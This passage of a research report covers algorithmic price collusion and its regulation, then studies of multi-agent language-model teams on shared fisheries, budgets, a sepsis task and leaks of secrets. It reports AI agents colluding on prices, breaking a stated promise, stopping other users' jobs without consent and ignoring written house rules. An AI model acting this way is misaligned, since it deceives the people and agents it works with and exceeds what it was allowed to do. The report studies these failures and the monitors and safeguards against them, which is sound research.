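| Both use Q-learning and have settled on high prices | High | They fail if the auditor knows their costs well enough |

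The audit therefore still works, but only if it covers every seller. The first seller passes while earning as much from the high prices as the second does, so its result can't be used to judge the market as a whole. If an overseas seller or a shop with handwritten price tags falls outside the audit, prices may stay high even though every audited seller complies. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues assume two sellers, a fixed total demand and full knowledge of how the rival chooses its prices, so their results don't show how often this happens in practice.

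### What the new rules ban

Lawmakers and prosecutors have so far concentrated on software that connects competitors. In the main case, the US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in 2024 over software that recommends rents to landlords. According to Fenwick's *DOJ’s RealPage Settlement*, they alleged that the software based its recommendations on confidential data from competing landlords and that RealPage discouraged landlords from making their own decisions. The alleged offence was still an agreement under section 1, with the software as the means of sharing information.

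In November 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) announced a proposed settlement with RealPage, subject to 60 days of public comment and a court's approval. It would bar RealPage from using competitors' nonpublic data in software that sets rents and from training its models on data from active leases. WRE News' *RealPage Reaches Settlement with DOJ Over Rent Collusion Case* (2025) reports that the company would pay no penalty and admit no wrongdoing. Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters': Trump DOJ Settles Price-Fixing Case With RealPage* quotes one critic as saying that the deal "gives a green light to algorithmic price-fixing across the economy".

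California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers all industries. It defines a common pricing algorithm as one that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law bans using such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or coercing others into adopting its recommended prices, but using one is not illegal in itself. New York's law, in force since December 2025, covers only residential rents. It prohibits landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the recommendation of software that collects and analyses data from several landlords.

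A city could go further and ban rent-setting software altogether. Hartline and colleagues interpret San Francisco's 2024 rule this way and object that such a ban also excludes software that would increase competition.

| Rule | What it targets | Does it cover separate programs that learn to keep prices high? |
|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act, section 1 | An agreement | No |
| RealPage settlement | One company's use of confidential data from competitors | No |
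| California's AB 325 | A shared algorithm combined with conspiracy or coercion | No |
| New York's law | Rent-setting software that combines landlords' data | No |
| Complete ban on pricing software | The software | Yes |
| Regret audit (proposed) | Each seller's record of prices | Yes, if the auditor knows enough about costs |
| Price ceiling | The price | Yes |

The programs in the experiments by Calvano and colleagues and by Fish and colleagues would comply with the first four rules. They shared no confidential data, and nobody coerced anyone. In California, two shops that use the same language model and show it each other's prices might count as users of a common pricing algorithm, but a court would still need to find a conspiracy or coercion.

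Prosecutors may try to stretch the existing law. In May 2026 Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official responsible for criminal antitrust enforcement, warned companies in a speech that Fish and colleagues quote: "'The model did it' is not compliance." The warning may encourage firms to supervise their software more closely, but prosecutors would still have to prove an agreement.

Rules about information could extend to public prices. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* recommends regulating what pricing algorithms can observe, and in Calvano and colleagues' experiment, removing the programs' memory was enough to bring prices close to the competitive level. But a seller that can't see its rivals' prices can't deliberately undercut them either. Such a rule also wouldn't affect the second seller in Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' model, which never observes its rival's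 prices.

### Should the law ban the outcome?

A ban on the outcome would apply whether the sellers met to agree on prices, licensed the same software or bought separate programs that learned to avoid price wars. Customers pay the same high price in each case. The ban would also give firms a reason to check what their software does, even where nobody intended any harm. A ban on agreements may discourage such checks, because a firm could be safer if it knows less.

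It is hard to say which prices are too high. GPT-5.2 charged an average price of 1.79, which is well above the competitive level if the product costs 1 per unit but would be competitive if it cost 1.37. If a regulator believed the cost was 1 and set a ceiling of 1.50, sellers whose actual cost was 1.37 would have a margin of only 0.13, and some might leave the market. High prices can also reflect a shortage or a better product, and they attract new sellers, which a ceiling would discourage.

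A ban on an outcome must also specify who is liable for it. In the river example, the authority could measure the pollution at one station and charge each firm for its part. In a market with pricing algorithms, each seller can lower its own price, but the competitive price depends on what the others charge, and a seller that cut its price alone might lose money in the price war that followed. A law that punished every seller in a market with high prices would also punish those that had tried to compete.

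The regret audit tests whether each seller responded to the market as a competitor would. It is a compromise between testing whether the sellers agreed and testing whether the market price is too high. Hartline and colleagues call it a consequentialist test because it judges a seller's record, not its software. A firm that tosses a coin to choose between a collusive program and an honest one passes if the coin picks the honest one.

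The audit seems most promising for large online marketplaces, where the platform already records every price and sale and could require sellers to log the costs they enter into their pricing software. For rents, where each flat is different and leases last a year, bans on pooling confidential data are easier to enforce, but they don't cover algorithms that learn independently to keep prices high. A direct limit on prices makes most sense where a regulator already knows the costs, as it often does for electricity networks and water companies.

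## Teams of language-model agents

A shield for two robots lists forbidden joint moves, but a team of language-model agents usually gets a sentence in its instructions, such as a requirement to catch 95 per cent of sepsis cases or a ban on revealing anyone's medical condition. Each agent then has to judge whether its own next step would contribute to the harm. When the harm is joint, the answer depends on what the other agents are doing.

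*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures among AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and lists seven factors that contribute to them, such as unequal information and a lack of trust. Pricing agents that keep prices high are colluding. Overfishing a shared lake is closer to conflict, because each agent wants more fish for itself. A team that misses an error because each member relies on the others to catch it has failed to coordinate. A secret that leaks through several individually harmless answers fits none of the three categories well, because the agents that answer may never interact.

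### Five agents and one lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents fish in a lake that holds at most 100 tons. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, find out what the others took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. A run lasts up to 12 months, but fishing ends for good if the stock falls below 5 tons. Two other versions use the same arithmetic for sheep on a pasture and factories on a river.

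The five agents can take half the stock each month without shrinking it, which is 10 tons each when the lake holds its full 100 tons. If each takes 12 tons instead, the stock falls to 80 tons, then to 40, and they empty the lake in the third month. Any one agent could prevent this by not fishing, because the other four would take only 48 tons a month. If each takes 13 tons, no agent can prevent it alone, because the other four would still empty the lake in the fifth month.

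This prohibition is easy to split into individual rules, since each agent could take a tenth of the stock. But the agents have to find such a rule themselves and agree to follow it. Most models tested in 2024 failed. The best, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for all 12 months in 53 per cent of runs across the three versions, while the smallest models exhausted it in the first month. When Piatti and colleagues told each agent what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount, the resource lasted four months longer on average. When they prevented agents running the better models from communicating, overuse rose by 22 per cent.

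Newer models still fail fairly often. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. In this version, each agent needs 7 tons a month and drops out permanently if it runs short, so the five agents together need 35 of the 50 tons that can be taken sustainably. Even with that margin, at least one agent survived to the end in only 72.5 per cent of runs, and all five survived in 52.5 per cent. The extra rule makes these results hard to compare directly with those from 2024. Most of the eight models are small or mid-sized, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

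Talking helps less when agents don't keep their word. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) describes a game in which three agents fish a lake that survives a total catch of up to 9 fish. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced that it would catch nothing, then caught 5, reasoning that this was safe because the others were catching nothing. If all three had reasoned this way, they would have caught 15 fish, which is more than the lake could survive.

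Agents can also fail by being too alike. In one experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents could complete eight jobs only if at least six requested option A and at least two requested option B. When every agent in a group saw a different random number, nine of the 24 groups completed all eight jobs, although the total number of requests for A hardly changed. The agents needed some difference between them to divide up the work.

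### One agent for everyone or one each

The fishing agents all have the same goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), by contrast, studied agents that work for different people with different requests. It compared one agent that served everyone with a team in which each person had their own agent. The table gives success rates for two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. The agents in these teams could message each other.

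| Setting | What the users share | Measure of success | One agent: Opus 5 / Sonnet 5 | Team: Opus 5 / Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing | A budget for AI use | Value of finished work, as % of the best possible | 64 / 32 | 30 / 12 |
| Software release | Test machines before a deadline | Value of merged changes, as % of the best possible | 92 / 93 | 81 / 78 |
| Clinic | A full calendar | % of urgent patients booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84.3 / 74.2 | 70.5 / 65.3 |
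| Group orders and trips | A basket or booking | % of cases where one user's special request is met | 88 / 75 | 44 / 37 |

In one of the computing scenarios, the users' jobs need 288 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model produces), but the budget is 100 million. All the jobs start automatically, so unless someone decides whose jobs to cancel, the budget runs out while many are unfinished, though no single job causes this. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen.

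Agents based on GPT and Qwen models were less reluctant and stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs in which this happened usually scored higher, so the group gained from conduct the affected users would probably have objected to.

When Paliskara and colleagues gave teams with a shared budget a lead, an agent that had no jobs of its own and directed the others, scores rose at every team size. With an instruction to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight even beat the single agent. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the lead was told to put the budget where it would do the most good, while the single agent was told only to do its best for everyone.

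### House rules that agents read and broke

Paliskara and colleagues also tested written prohibitions for the group orders. The house rules prohibited agents from checking out before everyone had something in the basket, and from changing another person's items without a message from that person's agent. With the rules in their instructions, Opus 5 teams met the special request in 58 per cent of runs, compared with 44 per cent without them, and Sonnet 5 teams in 61 per cent, compared with 37. But agents still made more than 90 per cent of the harmful changes to other people's items before any message from the owner's agent.

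A check in the ordering software that refused a checkout until the agent had read all its messages helped more. When the researchers reran cases in which teams had failed, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 73 per cent of them with the check and 46 per cent with no changes. For Sonnet 5 the figures were 62 and 30 per cent. The check works like a simple shield and requires no information about what anybody ordered. Letting only one lead agent check out made almost no difference, because the lead could also act before reading the messages.

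At the clinic, the researchers told agents to book urgent patients the same day, act on what they heard from other callers, and finish the booking before ending the call. These instructions in words raised success from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent for Opus 5 and from 65.3 to 91.8 per cent for Sonnet 5, above the single agent in both cases. One likely reason is that they told each agent what to do for its own patient, so it could follow them without waiting for anyone else, which was not possible with the house rules.

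### When safety is nobody's task

Agents that share a goal can still produce a result that each of them would have prevented if acting alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams on two programming tasks and ten consulting proposals.

In the main task, the agents build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program should catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average, but it can't do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis, so the program would have to treat at least 27 patients to reach 95 per cent, at an average cost of at least $1,445. Within the budget, even a perfect program could treat only 14 patients and would miss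 half the cases. The agents therefore have to choose between safety and cost. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases that their program catches.

The other program recommends 50 news articles out of 90. At most 5 per cent of the 50 should be misinformation, and together they should attract 5 million views. These goals also conflict, because the most popular articles are mostly false. A full list of 50 can't meet the misinformation limit, since only 45 of the 90 articles are genuine.

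The basic team had a manager and eight programmers, all using the same model. The manager split the work into eight parts, and the programmers could not talk to each other. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models. They compared the teams with a single agent given either the plain task or the task plus two sentences about its responsibility for safety. A remedy counted as successful if it brought the team's score into the range between the single agent's two scores.

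Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap between team and single agent of any model on the sepsis task, at almost 60 percentage points, and the smallest on the news task, at 3 points. Testing a model alone, or testing its team on one task, would therefore not have predicted how the team performed on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the gap largely to diffusion of responsibility, a term from studies of bystanders who fail to help in emergencies because others are present. The concept concerns whether agents act before a harm occurs, unlike the tests that divide blame among robots afterward. An agent that writes one part of the program may never run the whole program on patient data, so it doesn't see the missed cases. If it does see them, it may ignore them, explain them away or leave them to another agent.

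To measure this, another model read the records of every run and noted, with a supporting quotation for each finding, whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. On average over the five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Among runs that matched on these three behaviours, the difference was only 3.9 points, so the behaviours statistically account for 84 per cent of the gap. This does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers assigned the team structures at random but only observed the behaviours. On the news task, the same behaviours accounted for 16 per cent of the gap, and the effect was not statistically significant.

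### Why a safety lead helped more than a group chat

The researchers tried several remedies. In one, the manager made one of the programmers the safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any file. In another, the manager wrote a specification for everyone, called the safety document, before dividing up the work. The table shows how many percentage points each remedy added to the basic team's score on the sepsis task, with the single agent's advantage for comparison.

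| Model | Single agent | Group chat | Safety document | Safety lead | Document and lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 54.2 | 53.5 | 78.9 | 84.2 |
| Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 15.9 | 15.8 | 23.1 | 29.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | −2.8 | 7.3 | 37.6 | 36.1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 15.9 | 19.1 |
| Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 10.5 | −0.6 | 10.9 |

The lead helped mainly by restoring testing and fixing, since one agent now had a reason to run the whole program and permission to repair any faults it found. The document hardly affected either. It seems to have made each programmer more cautious within its own part, which would explain why the two remedies worked best together.

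A group chat let agents raise problems, but no agent had the job of looking for them. The chat helped Mythos Preview greatly but did not help Opus 4.6. Having agents review each other's work did not close the gap, even when the researchers told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap either. That instruction is the simplest way to divide the prohibition among agents in words, because it gives each the same duty, but an agent may still expect one of the other seven to run the test.

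The safety lead helped less on the news task. Averaged over the models, a lead alone added 1.5 points, the document added 5.3 and both together added 8.5, while the single agent's advantage was 12.4 points. On the consulting proposals, some of which involved requests such as evading sanctions, the gap was clearest for Opus 4.1, the oldest model. An independent ethics lead raised its teams above the single agent.

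A high safety score on the sepsis task is not necessarily a good result either, because a program can catch every case by treating everybody, at $4,000 per patient. Such a program meets the safety goal by giving up the other goal, as robots do when they avoid collisions by standing still.

### Harmless answers that reveal a secret

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) gives an example in which three company agents answer questions about customers. One can match customer numbers to names, another has purchase records, and the third has insurance records. A questioner asks each an ordinary question and learns from the combined answers that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought equipment to check himself for one.

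The prohibition is a condition on all the answers together. Let K be what the questioner already knows, Aᵢ the answers that agent *i* has given, and *s* the secret. A rule for each agent separately would be:

*s* cannot be inferred from K ∪ Aᵢ, for every *i*.

The team needs a stronger condition:

*s* cannot be inferred from K ∪ A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ.

Every agent can satisfy the first condition while the team breaks the second. One way to split the prohibition among the agents is to forbid the agent that holds the names from answering any questions. This protects the secret, but it also blocks useful combinations, such as matching records to find duplicate insurance claims.

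Patil and colleagues tested defences in 119 scenarios, some with a harmful combination and some with a harmless one. The questioner was an agent with a ready-made plan of questions, so the tests are close to a worst case. The table shows how often each defence kept the secret from the questioner and how often harmless requests still succeeded.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B: secret kept / harmless request met (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro: same (%) | GPT-5: same (%) |
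|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reasons about its own data | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| It also has a list of sensitive combinations | 35.8 / 76.4 | 33.7 / 67.3 | 75.9 / 64.4 |
| It also sees earlier questions | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| It also estimates what the questioner knows | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| One agent votes several times; any "no" blocks | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
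| Agents share their histories and vote; any "no" blocks | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

A list of forbidden combinations barely helped the two weaker models, even though it specified the prohibition almost exactly. GPT-5 used the list and the earlier questions much better. Asking an agent to work out what the questioner already knew protected most secrets with all three models, but the share of harmless requests that Gemini fulfilled fell from 66 to 53 per cent.

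Patil and colleagues favour the last defence, in which the agents pool their histories, because it lets more harmless requests succeed. Pooling has at most a small advantage on their combined measure, which is the average of the two percentages. With Qwen it scores 78.4, compared with 78.7 for a single agent voting several times, and with GPT-5 the list and earlier questions do slightly better. Pooling also requires the agents to exchange records of who asked what, which separate companies might be unable or unwilling to do.

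### Laws, contracts and fines

Several projects in 2026 replaced rules written as sentences with rules that a program carries out. In Rehm's fishery, agents could write laws as short programs. Software tested each proposal, the agents voted, and laws that passed applied automatically. When fish were plentiful, the share of runs in which nobody starved rose from 52.5 to 75.0 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

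Laws barely helped when the lake shrank until it could feed only four of the five agents. The share of runs without starvation was 2.5 per cent with laws and zero without them. Agents often proposed removing a member, which would have saved the rest, but they usually voted against it. In a controlled test of one such law, they voted for it 8 per cent of the time when a preview named the agent to be removed, and 55 per cent of the time when the removal was in the future and the preview named nobody. A ban on collapse doesn't determine who has to bear the loss, and the agents seem to have found a law easier to accept before that was decided. Giving the group a reserve of 100 units at the start raised the success rate to 27.5 per cent, almost always without removing anyone.

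The form of an agreement can affect whether agents cooperate successfully. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, had pairs of agents cross a board on which each step uses up a chip of the right colour. On some boards, neither agent could finish without the other's chips. Both finished in 61 per cent of these games without a contract, in 79 per cent when software turned their agreement into code and enforced it, and in 46 per cent when the contract stayed in ordinary language and another model interpreted it at each move.

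The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually too few to reach the goal. Agents with a contract written in words then arranged fewer extra swaps, and often gave the contract as their reason for refusing a swap. The six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, are old by late 2026, and stronger models might notice that their contract did not cover enough squares.

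*Institutional AI* compares a written ban with enforcement in a simulated market where two firms tend to take one product each instead of competing. Adding a ban on dividing the market to the agents' instructions brought no reliable improvement. A monitor that watched the firms' output and imposed warnings, fines and suspensions under published rules cut severe collusion from 50 to 5.6 per cent of runs. The idea behind it is that a selfish agent will comply if

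p × S ≥ Δπ,

where Δπ is the extra profit per round from colluding, *p* is the chance that collusion triggers a sanction, and S is the expected loss from the sanction. If colluding earns an extra 100 and the chance is one in four, the sanction has to cost the firm at least 400.

### From simulations to working teams

Most of these experiments deliberately make failure likely. The sepsis team can't meet both of its goals, the computing budget never covers all the jobs, and the questioner starts with a correct plan. The failure rates are therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary teams fail. In other ways, the simulations are easier than real life. GovSim gives every agent the same role and the same right to fish, as *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out, and the agents know how fast the fish population recovers.

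The comparisons between arrangements are more informative, but they come from few models and tasks. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and Claude models also judged much of the behaviour in their study and in *Worse Together*. Repeating such work is expensive, since a single pass through 74 of the scenarios in *Worse Together* with Opus 5 teams uses about 3.4 billion tokens.

Real agents already meet in some of these settings, such as queues for merging code and shared food orders. A company that runs all the agents on a project can name a safety lead and check whether the lead tests the whole system. Paliskara and colleagues acknowledge that agents belonging to strangers have no manager to appoint one. The operator of the shared service may then be the only party able to enforce a joint rule, for example by refusing an order until each agent has read its messages.
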